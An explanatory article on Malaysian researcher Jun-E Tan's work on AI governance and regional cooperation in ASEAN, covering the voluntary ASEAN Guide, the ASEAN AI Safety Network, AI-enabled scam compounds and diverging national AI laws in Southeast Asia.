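# Jun-E Tan on AI governance and regional cooperation in ASEAN

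## Jun-E Tan, ASEAN and its voluntary guide on AI

Jun-E Tan is a Malaysian policy researcher who works on digital rights and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia. She has written on these subjects since about 2019, including how the region's states could cooperate through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), an intergovernmental body of eleven members. ASEAN's main text on AI is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a voluntary document that the members' digital ministers endorsed in February 2024.

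### Tan's career and writing

Tan earned a first degree in information systems engineering, then a master's in public policy at the University of Malaya and a doctorate in communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to the Khazanah Research Institute's page *Jun-E Tan*. She came to AI through digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy and free expression applied to digital technology. In December 2019, as an independent researcher, she published a paper on the concept of digital rights in Southeast Asia and on building a movement around it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Jun-E Tan*.

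EngageMedia, a non-profit that works on digital rights in the Asia-Pacific, published much of her early writing on AI. EngageMedia (2020) produced a three-part series with her on AI and human rights. Another series dealt with AI ethics, and EngageMedia's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia* summarises its argument that ethical guidelines have little substance and can serve as window dressing while attention drifts away from legal regulation. She also wrote about the rivalry between the United States and China, including in a February 2022 article in The Diplomat, *What Does the US-China AI Rivalry Mean For Southeast Asia?*.

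Tan later joined the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, as a senior research associate. The institute's list of her publications there begins in August 2024 with a discussion paper on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers, among platform workers in Southeast Asia. Her report *AI Governance in Malaysia: Risks, Challenges and Pathways Forward* followed in January 2025, and a three-part commentary on "AI slop", or low-grade machine-made content, came later that year. Most of this work is about Malaysia or AI in general, and a modest share is about ASEAN. She was still at the institute in June 2026, when she was a discussant at a roundtable described in KRI's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026).

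### The 2021 report

Tan set out her early regional thinking most fully in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia*, which EngageMedia published in December 2021. In it, she examines how civil society (non-profits, advocacy groups and researchers outside government and business) can take part in AI governance or otherwise protect the public. According to EngageMedia's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*, she interviewed AI experts and academics who work on governance, human rights and technology, and used the interviews to map the region's weaknesses. The interviews provide informed judgements about the region but do not measure how common any of the problems are.

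One weakness was uneven AI readiness, meaning a country's capacity to develop, use and govern AI. Tan found a great disparity between governments in their ability to use AI for public services, as EngageMedia reported in The Jakarta Post, *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia's smart cities* (2022). Another weakness was dependence on imports, as Southeast Asia mostly uses technology from China and the United States. In its introduction to a podcast interview with Tan about the report, EngageMedia linked the region's history as a consumer of technology to its difficulty in adapting to AI and governing it.

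In EngageMedia's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*, Tan reports that some of her interviewees expected companies to exploit people's data with or without foreign involvement, because the region's data protection rules were weak or did not exist. She concludes that governments should first build strong regulation at home, so that people need not rely on the goodwill of whoever owns the technology.

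The region's politics made the legal gap more serious. Tan pointed to creeping authoritarianism. EngageMedia's article in The Jakarta Post named seven countries, including Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand, that used at least two of three kinds of surveillance technology: smart city systems, facial recognition and smart policing. The article also listed a digital divide, low digital literacy, a lack of adequate AI laws, and institutions too weak to implement such laws.

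She therefore advised policymakers to ask first whether the people meant to use an AI system need or want it, and to write into law ethical judgements about what AI may and may not do. Civil society can identify risks that officials miss. She told EngageMedia that civil society groups should make themselves heard by joining larger national and regional groups that deal with policymakers, and by collecting accounts of people's lived experience of AI in the region.

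### How ASEAN makes decisions

A regional response to these problems has to go through ASEAN, which its members designed to protect their independence. ASEAN makes decisions by consensus. Governments consult until no member objects, so a single determined government can block or weaken a proposal. Members also commit not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Putra (2024) treats non-interference and a preference for dialogue as the core of what diplomats call the "ASEAN Way".

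ASEAN differs most from the European Union in lawmaking. The EU has a parliament and a council that can pass a regulation, such as its AI Act, that applies directly in every member state. ASEAN has no central legislative body, as Fong (2024) points out in *From Paper to Practice*. Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, considers a light-touch guide more suitable for that reason, and because the members differ so much in digital capability and regulatory capacity.

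*Hard law* consists of legally binding rules, such as statutes and treaties. For example, organisations that handle personal data in the Philippines must comply with the country's Data Privacy Act of 2012. *Soft law* consists of guidelines, principles and declarations that state expectations but that nobody can enforce in court. The ASEAN Guide is soft law. ASEAN members can create hard law together by signing a treaty, but each government must consent to be bound.

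### What the ASEAN Guide contains

The idea for the Guide came from the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, which called for regional best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. According to Fong, the drafters drew on views from all member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside powers with which it has formal relations) and industry. They also consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

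The Guide is written mainly for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and only two of its sections are for policymakers. ASEAN limited it to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications" of "traditional" AI, which in practice means systems that predict, classify or recommend, not generative AI. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide does not replace any existing or future law. ASEAN (2024) presented it to companies as "business-friendly" and promoted it at a dialogue in June 2024 for which Microsoft was a knowledge partner.

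The Guide opens with seven principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, describes them as similar to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies.

| Principle | What it means for an organisation |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose when AI plays a part in a decision, and give reasons that people can follow |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct what the tests find |
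| Security and safety | Assess risks before release, guard against attacks and let humans step in |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit, avoid manipulative interfaces and consider the effect on jobs |
| Privacy and data governance | Follow data protection law, obtain consent or another legal basis, and collect nothing irrelevant |
| Accountability and integrity | Assign responsibility for the system's decisions, and record and correct errors |
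| Robustness and reliability | Check that the system performs consistently and copes with faulty or unexpected input |

Most of the remaining text explains how organisations can apply the principles. It covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, management of the system from design to monitoring, and communication with the people it affects.

The guidance on human involvement is the most distinctive part. An organisation first estimates how severe the harm from a system could be and how likely it is. It should consider people's lives, livelihoods and privacy, the integrity of markets, and whether the damage is reversible. If severity and probability are both low, the risk is minimal and the system may run with little human intervention. If either is high, the system is high-risk and humans should control it closely. Systems in between are medium-risk, and the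 appropriate control depends on the system and the industry. The meaning of "harm" and the way to calculate it also vary by sector, so organisations must draw many of the lines between tiers themselves.

ASEAN then distinguishes three arrangements:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: the system only recommends, and a person decides. A doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of a prediction is the Guide's example.
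- *Human-over-the-loop*: the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does.
- *Human-out-of-the-loop*: the system acts without any human override. Product recommendations on a shopping site fall here.

Systems with a high probability of severe harm should generally have a human in the loop, except where a person could not usefully take part, such as in high-speed financial trading. The Guide also warns about automation bias, where a reviewer who has seen the system get it right hundreds of times may click "approve" out of habit and miss the occasional error.

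### A loan decision under the Guide

Suppose a bank in the Philippines wants software to assess personal loan applications. Before it collects any data, the bank should define the system's purpose, decide who is accountable for it and assess the risks. A large bank might set up an ethics committee with members from several disciplines. A small lender may find that too burdensome, and the Guide allows it to focus on the risks such a committee would manage.

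The Guide has no fixed category for loans, though it mentions credit scoring among the uses that could perpetuate discrimination. A wrongful refusal could cause someone to lose a home or a business, and the bank may well rate that harm as severe. If so, the bank would keep a human in the loop. The software would make a recommendation, and a loan officer who understood the main factors behind it would make the decision.

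The bank's past loan records may contain few borrowers from some regions or ethnic groups, in which case the model would learn little about them. Even if the bank removes ethnicity from the records, an applicant's address may stand in for it, which the Guide lists as proxy bias. The bank should avoid basing decisions on protected characteristics, but it may use them to check whether the results are unfair to a group. It also has to comply with the Data Privacy Act, which is binding whether or not the bank follows the Guide.

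While building the model, the bank should document how the model was selected and trained, and work out how to explain its results. If the inner workings are too complex for a customer to follow, a counterfactual explanation can help, such as ASEAN's example, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". A bank that buys its model from a vendor can use the contract to require the vendor to supply such information, and can ask for a model card, a short document on the model's intended uses and test performance.

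Then the bank tests the system for fairness and fitness for purpose, puts it into service and monitors it. A recession might change applicants' finances so much that the old data no longer resemble the new cases. The Guide treats this as data drift, and the remedy is to retest the model and retrain it on recent records.

At the last stage, the bank should tell the applicant that it uses AI and how the AI affects the decision. It should give her a feedback channel for correcting mistakes in her data and a review channel for challenging a decision that materially affects her. If the bank had chosen full automation, human review of a significant decision "would be reasonable", in the Guide's words. The bank should also consider whether to let her opt out of the automated process. A bank that skipped all these steps would not break any ASEAN rule, although it might break Philippine law.

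### Recommendations to governments and later additions

The national recommendations are mainly about building capacity. ASEAN encourages governments to train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, inform citizens about the technology's benefits and dangers, and promote tools that help businesses apply the Guide. For example, a government could offer short-term grants to companies starting to use AI, or open selected public data to developers. ASEAN also suggests help for workers whose jobs change or disappear, including retraining and access to other employment.

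The three regional proposals were to set up an ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, to adapt the Guide to generative AI, and to compile a compendium of cases in which organisations had put the Guide into practice. The working group would have representatives from each member state and oversee the work in the region. The Guide already has examples from six organisations, including the Indonesian platform company Gojek, the Aboitiz Group and Singapore's education ministry. It also has a template for assessing risk.

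ASEAN adapted the guide to generative AI in 2025 with the Expanded Guide. The 2024 text had listed the issues the expansion would need to address: factual errors and disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, intellectual property, confidentiality, embedded bias, and people's tendency to treat a machine as human. It also called for guidance on how developers and deployers should share responsibility, and on how to tell AI-generated content from authentic material. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that national laws take precedence over both documents.

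Under the 2024 design, the Working Group's members put the recommendations into effect, advise countries that wish to adopt parts of the Guide, and consult industry where appropriate. The Responsible AI Roadmap supplements the guidance with a regional programme for 2025 to 2030. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders announced an ASEAN AI Safety Network for safety research, capacity building and coordination.

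## Why Tan wants Southeast Asian states to cooperate on AI

Tan backed the idea of the AI Safety Network in June 2025, four months before ASEAN's leaders announced it, in an article titled *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*. She and her co-author, Bryan Yeoh, a manager at the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (MYCentre4IR), declare equal authorship. MYCentre4IR published the article and had a stake in the matter, because it also led the network's feasibility study that year.

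Governments were then turning from regulating AI to speeding up its development. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI risks, the February summit in Paris had moved away from the safety focus of earlier summits, and the EU had dropped a proposed directive on liability for AI. Trade wars were also straining international cooperation, so the two authors asked what Southeast Asia should do for itself.

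### The argument step by step

Tan starts from the uneven AI readiness of Southeast Asian states. Singapore regularly leads rankings of how prepared governments are for AI, while Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia are still working on internet connections and basic digital services. People across the region will therefore experience the risks of AI differently. These differences might be a reason to help the less prepared states, but they do not explain why Singapore should treat those states' problems as its own.

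Yeoh and Tan call cross-border harm the primary reason to raise the whole region's readiness. If criminals in a poorly governed area can use AI against people anywhere, a country's safety depends partly on its neighbours.

They conclude that AI would be safer for everyone if all the states cooperated on capacity building, incident monitoring and data sharing. Incident monitoring means recording cases in which AI causes harm, so that others can watch for similar cases. For example, if Thai banks logged a new deepfake trick, Malaysian banks could warn their customers before anyone tried it there. The authors expect safer AI to increase public trust and understanding, which would help people adopt the technology.

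Common standards would cut businesses' compliance costs. A company that sells hiring software in six countries could test and document it once if all six accepted the same evidence. However, the ASEAN Guide is voluntary and does not oblige regulators to do so.

Finally, Yeoh and Tan argue that a united bloc of 700 million people would have a better chance in negotiations with stronger states and large technology companies. A company loses little by ignoring a small country's demands, but it would lose much more by leaving the whole region. Adrian Marcellus, the head of MYCentre4IR, similarly hoped the network would give members a "better voice on the global stage", according to Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. A large population gives governments leverage only if they make the same demand and none of them settles separately.

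Cross-border harm is the main reason for cooperation in this argument, because only it gives a well-prepared state a safety reason to invest in a less prepared one. Lower compliance costs and better bargaining are reasons to cooperate on almost any kind of trade.

### Three risks and the role of readiness

The article's account of readiness comes from *AI Governance in Malaysia* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which KRI published in January 2025. The report gathered the views of people involved in Malaysia's AI policy. KRI interviewed more than 20 of them, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, and held a roundtable with officials, businesses, academics, civil society groups and independent experts. As with Tan's 2021 interviews, the results are informed judgements. The study covered only Malaysia, and Yeoh and Tan applied its categories to the region.

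The first of the report's three risks is *being left behind*. A country that is slow to adopt AI may miss gains in productivity and health, and its traditional firms may lose out to more digital competitors at home and abroad. It is unusual to count this as an AI risk, since the harm comes from having too little of the technology. The report describes this risk as potentially critical for developing countries.

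*Unsafe AI and unintended consequences* covers two kinds of danger. One is accidents, such as a driverless car that malfunctions or a biased model trained on poor data. The other is structural harm, in which AI worsens existing social problems. A system might work as its makers intended and still put people out of work or widen inequality.

*Malicious use* includes cyberattacks, fraud, and practices that may be legal but ethically doubtful, such as some disinformation. According to excerpts in The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI’s impact crucial for governance framework* (2025), the report's main concern is that attacks that used to be costly and out of most people's reach become cheap and easy to scale with AI.

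Tan and colleagues separate these risks from a lack of readiness. They noticed that some of the concerns raised in interviews were really about a society's poor preparation for AI. They sort readiness into governance, capabilities, education and resources. For example, a flawed medical model is a risk, and a health ministry where nobody can examine the model has a gap in readiness that makes the risk worse.

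Readiness affects exposure to each risk in a different way:

- *Being left behind*: firms cannot adopt AI well without skilled workers and money, and KRI found that Malaysia's rules made it hard for the public and private sectors to share information.
- *Unsafe AI*: weak governance lets badly designed systems into use, and most small businesses probably do not know what compliance their AI products need.
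- *Malicious use*: people who know little about digital risks or their own rights are easier to exploit.

This distinction is useful for countries that import most of their AI. They have little say in how a foreign company builds a model, but they can train inspectors and inform the public. However, more readiness does not reduce every danger. A country that adopts AI faster has more systems that can fail, and good preparation at home only partly protects against criminals who work from abroad.

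### The scam compounds

Yeoh and Tan illustrate cross-border harm with the "scam farms" of Myanmar and Cambodia, which quickly adopted AI to automate and expand online fraud. They cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people from the region and beyond had been trafficked and forced to carry out the scams.

A compound typically has high walls, barbed wire and armed guards. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reports in *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2024) that the owner rents space to criminal groups, and that a single site may house many of them, each targeting different countries. Recruiters use fake job adverts to bring in workers, who then have to defraud strangers online, often through a fake romance or cryptocurrency investment.

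The gangs use AI to write convincing messages and to fake faces and voices during live calls, and machine translation lets them approach victims in many languages at once, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). They then launder the money through cryptocurrency and underground banks. A single fraud may involve a worker trafficked from one country, a compound in another and a victim in a third, so no national police force is likely to hold all the evidence.

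The article puts the resulting losses at $18 billion to $37 billion "globally" in 2023, but the original UNODC estimate covers only victims in twelve countries and territories of East and Southeast Asia. These are six ASEAN members (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) plus China, Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The estimate excludes victims elsewhere, including in the United States, where reported losses exceeded $5.6 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW.

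In other respects, the figure is too broad for the example. It includes scams run from outside Myanmar and Cambodia, although UNODC attributes a predominant share to organised crime groups in Southeast Asia. It also includes frauds that involved no AI, so it indicates the size of the scam industry rather than how much AI added to it.

The calculation depends heavily on how many victims go to the authorities. UNODC divided the losses reported in each place by the reporting rate, so $100 million in reported losses would give an estimate of $1 billion at a rate of 10%, but $500 million at 20%. The agency also multiplied the estimated number of people working in scam centres by the average sum each brings in. This gave a similar result, but UNODC warned that both inputs were uncertain.

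Its latest estimate is much higher, at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion lost to scams in 2025, according to Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026) for the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. That is at least three times the 2023 figure, according to RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026), but the two are not directly comparable because the new total also includes Australia and New Zealand.

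| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion | 2023 | Victims' losses | Twelve countries and territories in East and Southeast Asia |
| $27.4–36.5 billion | Per year, published in 2024 | Gangs' proceeds | Scam centres in ten ASEAN countries |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | 2025 | Victims' losses | East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand |

### Is this a problem for AI governance or for the police?

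Criminal gangs will not follow a guide to responsible AI, and ASEAN's leaders treat scams mainly as a matter for police and courts. In the statement ASEAN (2025) issued after the October 2025 summit, they commended a declaration on online scams by the ministers responsible for transnational crime, welcomed a working group on money laundering and looked forward to signing an extradition treaty. AI safety comes later in the statement, among economic matters, and the leaders left its coordination to digital officials. Research on AI safety would do little about corruption, which UNODC called the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026).

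When UNODC (2024) was released, the agency's analyst John Wojcik called generative AI a "powerful force multiplier" and said it had made sophisticated fraud possible for groups without technical skills. UNODC now expects gangs to adopt AI agents that find victims and launder money with less human direction. In 2026 it recommended a cross-border strategy that would connect enforcement across data, communications, finance and online marketplaces, as Fortune reported. Police would need help from banks, telephone companies and online platforms to carry out all of this. The shared records of AI incidents that Yeoh and Tan propose could help those companies recognise new methods of fraud.

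Even so, the compounds are better evidence for regional cooperation in general than for a regional body on AI safety. A faulty medical or lending system sold in several member states would be more direct evidence for such a body, since its makers would have a reputation to protect and regulators could share their findings about it. The article gives no such example.

### Can such different countries agree?

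Southeast Asian states differ in their readiness for AI, which makes cooperation worthwhile but also harder to arrange. A government that is still extending internet access may have few officials to apply a detailed standard on AI testing, while Singapore has little reason to accept a weak one. ASEAN decides by consensus, so either government could hold up an agreement.

Yeoh and Tan say countries should "grow together, at their own pace". They want Malaysia to lead programmes that help other members put the ASEAN Guide into practice. Letting countries move at different speeds would make it easier for everyone to join, but it would leave gaps between them for longer, and criminals look for such gaps. UNODC's 2026 report described syndicates as "jurisdiction shopping" for places with weak governance, according to DVB. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Cyber-Fraud, Underground Banking, and Technological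 Innovation Fuels Crime in SE Asia* likewise found that uneven enforcement and fragmented rules let networks move when one country threatens them. For the better-prepared members, the value of cooperation depends on how quickly it strengthens the weakest ones, because a common standard that those states cannot enforce would add little protection.

### Would a state act against a harm that brings it money?

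The article treats cooperation as being in every member's interest, which is doubtful for cooperation against the scam industry. Many of the victims live abroad, while the rent and bribes go to people near the compounds, some of whom may be able to influence policy. UNODC notes that organised crime in Myanmar has expanded into areas held by armed groups outside the state's control. The government might therefore be unable to close a compound there even if it wanted to.

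Yeoh and Tan do not discuss this problem, but the Cambodian government has responded to it. DW reported that the government's spokesman, Pen Bona, said Cambodia was itself a victim of the industry and was committed to fighting it, and that the prime minister chaired a special commission on it. Being harmed by the industry would give Cambodia its own reason to cooperate.

Crackdowns have had mixed results. A 2025 crackdown in Myanmar led to the release of around 7,000 workers from more than 50 countries. China had pushed for it, so it is better evidence of what pressure from a powerful neighbour can do than of what ASEAN can do. In Cambodia, gangs have moved into villas and other smaller sites, where the authorities find them harder to catch. Fortune quoted Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, as saying of the large centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." Some groups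 have moved to Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025.

Conflict between members is another obstacle to cooperation. In November 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, warned that the ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia could collapse, according to The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026). Two governments that may soon fight again are unlikely to share police intelligence freely.

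### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Yeoh and Tan hoped that the network would support safety research, make members' approaches more compatible and give ASEAN a single voice in debates that richer countries dominate. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration establishing it on 26 October 2025. Much as Yeoh and Tan had in their article, the leaders recognised fraud, cross-border harm and uneven technical capacity among the problems.

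Under the declaration, the network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop national and regional safeguards. It supports the senior digital officials and the existing Working Group on AI Governance without replacing either. Participation is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, so the network cannot make a company withdraw a dangerous system or a government report an incident. The leaders did name civil society as a partner, and Tan has long wanted such groups to have a part in AI governance.

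Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and made it one of the economic priorities of its year as ASEAN's chair. The digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and MYCentre4IR then did the feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) by MyDIGITAL, the centre's parent organisation. Malaysia also offered to host a permanent secretariat. A council of senior ASEAN officials would set the network's strategic direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

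The leaders left ministers to settle the funding, with Malaysia responsible for bringing them a formal proposal. This gap is important because a regional body meant to train officials in poorer states might not meet its goals without enough money. KRI had given the same warning about ambitious AI governance goals in its report on Malaysia.

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected the office to start work in early 2026 (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*). In January, the digital ministers met in Hanoi and endorsed the declaration, and Gobind confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). It is unclear from public statements since then whether the secretariat has opened, how many staff it has or who pays for it. Malaysia was still pressing for regional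 safeguards in November 2026, when it called for ASEAN and China to work more closely on AI governance (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026).

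## National differences and the limits of voluntary regional rules

ASEAN's members share a voluntary guide on AI, but each makes its own laws, and by late 2026 those laws had begun to diverge. Yeoh and Tan want Malaysia to use the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance to help other members apply the ASEAN Guide and the Expanded Guide, with each country moving at its own pace. They do not call for binding regional rules. Tan's KRI articles on regulation cover Malaysian law and recommend that Malaysia take an active part in making global rules, but they do not discuss whether regional rules should be binding.

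### Tan's recommendations for Malaysia

Tan's advice on national regulation is more detailed. In August 2024, KRI held a roundtable in Kuala Lumpur to discuss early findings from the study behind its Malaysia report. *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (Tan, 2024) reports two quick polls taken there. Of 31 votes, 25 favoured standards over laws as the main tool of AI governance. In the other poll, 23 of 30 favoured separate rules for sectors such as finance and healthcare over one general law. Tan warned that the sample was not representative and that the choices were not really either-or. Some participants came from businesses that would have to comply with any new rules, which may have raised the vote for standards.

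The participants agreed that government agencies ran their AI projects separately and duplicated one another's work. They broadly supported KRI's proposal for a central AI agency but argued over whether it should also oversee regulation. Tan suggested that the agency carry out the national AI strategy, connect experts in different fields and inform the public about AI's effects. By the time she wrote, the Cabinet had approved a National AI Office, which she thought could take on some of this work.

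KRI's January 2025 report put national coordination first among its six recommendations because the other five depend on it, according to The Edge Malaysia. The report also recommended an "agile and fit-for-purpose" regulatory framework. Tan and her KRI colleague Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden explained the idea in Malay Mail a month later. They argued that too many rules could slow adoption and leave Malaysia behind, while too few would expose people to unsafe systems and malicious use. They therefore recommended a mix of laws, standards and guidelines that would start fairly soft and might have to become stricter later.

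The authors advised legal experts to start by finding and filling the gaps in existing laws. If Malaysia did pass a general AI law, stakeholders had suggested a modular one, which would combine a basic framework law with sectoral rules and technical standards. The health ministry, for example, could then update its testing standard for diagnostic software without Parliament having to amend the main law. The authors also expected oversight to depend on legal requirements for transparency or mandatory reporting. This is an important limit on the voluntary approach, since regulators can learn little from failures that companies don't report.

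The advice is softer than Tan's earlier writing for EngageMedia, in which she criticised ethical guidelines as a distraction from legal regulation. The two positions are compatible if guidelines are a step towards law. The Malay Mail article links stricter rules to Malaysia's progress in developing and adopting AI, but it does not say how much progress would justify them.

KRI also warned against adopting foreign regulations wholesale, according to The Sun. Gong, who co-wrote the KRI report, argued in *Malaysia's Role in Global AI Governance* (2025) that Malaysia should first decide for itself how to deal with matters such as AI-generated content on social media, and then take the resulting practices to international discussions.

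### National laws in late 2026

| Country | Main approach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | A general AI law | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Thailand | A general AI law, with sector regulators deciding what is high-risk | Still a draft in September |
| Malaysia | An AI Governance Bill that would work alongside sectoral laws | Due in Parliament in early 2027 |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting signature in September |
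| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks alongside existing laws | No general AI law |

Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones, including documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Kashyap (2026) writes in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, but Vietnam went ahead on schedule.

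Thailand began drafting its AI law in 2023, using the EU's AI Act as a template, and then made little progress for two years. The agency in charge explained that the draft needed to suit local circumstances, Kristina Fong reports in *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (Fulcrum, February 2026). The draft leaves sector regulators to decide which uses are high-risk, because they know their own fields and a wrong classification could burden businesses needlessly.

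Indonesia has also been slower than expected to adopt its AI framework. Fong thought the president would sign it in early 2026, but Kashyap found two regulations still pending in September. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*, a ministry has meanwhile set out national principles in circular letters, and the financial regulator has issued AI guidelines for banks.

Malaysia's plans changed most during the year. In February, the digital ministry expected to bring its AI governance Bill to Parliament in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July and gave the public three weeks to comment. By October, the minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to introduce the Bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

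According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the July proposals, a new Central AI Authority would maintain the national risk framework, investigate incidents and help public bodies and companies comply. It could share the work with existing sector regulators that have enough legal power and expertise. AI developers and deployers would have to give "due regard" to five principles, including human dignity and accountability.

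The proposals divide AI systems into three tiers:

- *Unacceptable risk*: someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm. The law would ban it.
- *High risk*: nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. Developers and deployers would need risk assessments, documentation, human oversight and monitoring.
- *Low risk*: the system poses no foreseeable material harm. Only the general principles and lighter compliance measures would apply.

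"Harm" here means death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a constitutional liberty, or a breach of any written law. The last category could be very wide. A chatbot that might infringe copyright would seem to risk breaking a written law, so it could count as high-risk. But the ban depends on intent, so a reckless developer would face only the high-risk rules.

Gobind has said the Bill would complement existing laws and leave current agencies in charge of matters such as crime and consumer protection, according to Bernama. In November, he told Parliament that it would introduce incident reporting so that the government could spot patterns of risk and improve safeguards. He was also considering mandatory responses to high-risk uses, including companion chatbots that children might come to depend on emotionally, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for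 high-risk AI, says official* (2026). A separate national AI Safety Institute would research and test AI systems.

The structure resembles the modular law that KRI's stakeholders suggested, and mandatory incident reports would supply the information that Tan and Nik Syafiah considered necessary for oversight. The authority's enforcement powers would settle the dispute at the roundtable over whether a central body should regulate. However, Malaysia would be moving to binding rules about two years after Tan recommended a softer approach for the time being. In June 2026, she attended another roundtable, where participants broadly agreed that the Bill should fill gaps and not duplicate existing laws. The summary in the Tech for Good Institute's *Shaping AI governance in Malaysia* does not attribute that view to her or any other individual.

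### A hiring system in three countries

Suppose an Australian company sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore want to buy it.

In Vietnam, the company would first need to determine whether its product counts as high-risk under the law. If so, it would have to meet the stricter requirements and keep a local contact point. If the product also needed certification before use, the company would need a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country. An employer that already used the software when the law took effect would have until March 2027 to comply, but this extra time would not apply to a company that entered the market later.

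Malaysia has no AI law yet, so the company would face only general laws and voluntary guidelines. Under the July proposals, the company would be a developer and the employer would be a deployer. An employer that retrained the software on its staff records might be both. The law would cover any deployer established in Malaysia, even if the system were hosted in Australia.

The company might struggle to tell which Malaysian tier its product belonged in. The software would be high-risk if it could lead to a breach of another law or an unlawful loss of a constitutional liberty. If it disadvantaged some applicants without doing either, it could end up in the low-risk tier, because an unfair rejection is not in itself one of the four harms. The employer might still have to report a serious fault found before the software had rejected anyone, since the proposals allow for reports of near misses.

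In Singapore, the company could follow the government's Model AI Governance Framework and test its software with AI Verify, a public toolkit, but neither is required. The digital ministry, MDDI (2025), told Parliament that broad laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, already cover many AI risks. These laws concern how the employer treats applicants and their data, whether or not it uses AI.

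Following the ASEAN Guide would help the company prepare for all three countries, but no regulator would have to accept the results. The company would still need separate legal advice on its duties in each country.

Some repeated testing would be worthwhile even if the laws were identical. Kashyap points out that good results in English don't show how well a model handles a doctor's notes in Thai or a loan file in Indonesian. Similarly, software that ranks English CVs well might misread Vietnamese ones. Common rules could reduce the company's paperwork, but employers would still need evidence that the software works for their own applicants.

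### The case for binding regional rules

Kyle Dane Ballogan, a political science graduate in the Philippines, called for a binding ASEAN agreement on AI in *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, published in Modern Diplomacy in January 2026. He argued that members had adopted ASEAN's guidance unevenly because some lacked money, institutions or skills. He expected ASEAN to have difficulty aligning national responses to disinformation, cyberattacks and cross-border data flows without binding rules. His model was the EU's AI law, with its risk categories, sanctions, technical assistance and phased deadlines. He wanted the Philippines to start the work as ASEAN's chair in 2026 and Singapore to continue it in 2027.

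Malaysian civil society groups have a similar complaint about their own country's guidelines. In a policy paper with contributions from several of these groups, Naidu and kristin (2025) object that the guidelines are advisory and do not require organisations to disclose risk assessments or conduct independent audits before deploying AI. They want mandatory risk assessments and an independent oversight body. Tan was an expert reviewer of the paper. The paper's criticism applies at least as strongly to the ASEAN Guide, because Malaysia can replace its guidelines with a law, whereas ASEAN has no legislature.

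An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that AI governance in ASEAN may fragment as members follow different outside models. This would be especially hard on small firms, which make up about 97% of businesses in ASEAN and can rarely afford a compliance team for each market. The analysis proposes a regional review of whether members put the principles into practice, supported by national AI offices, technical help and funding, but does not call for a treaty.

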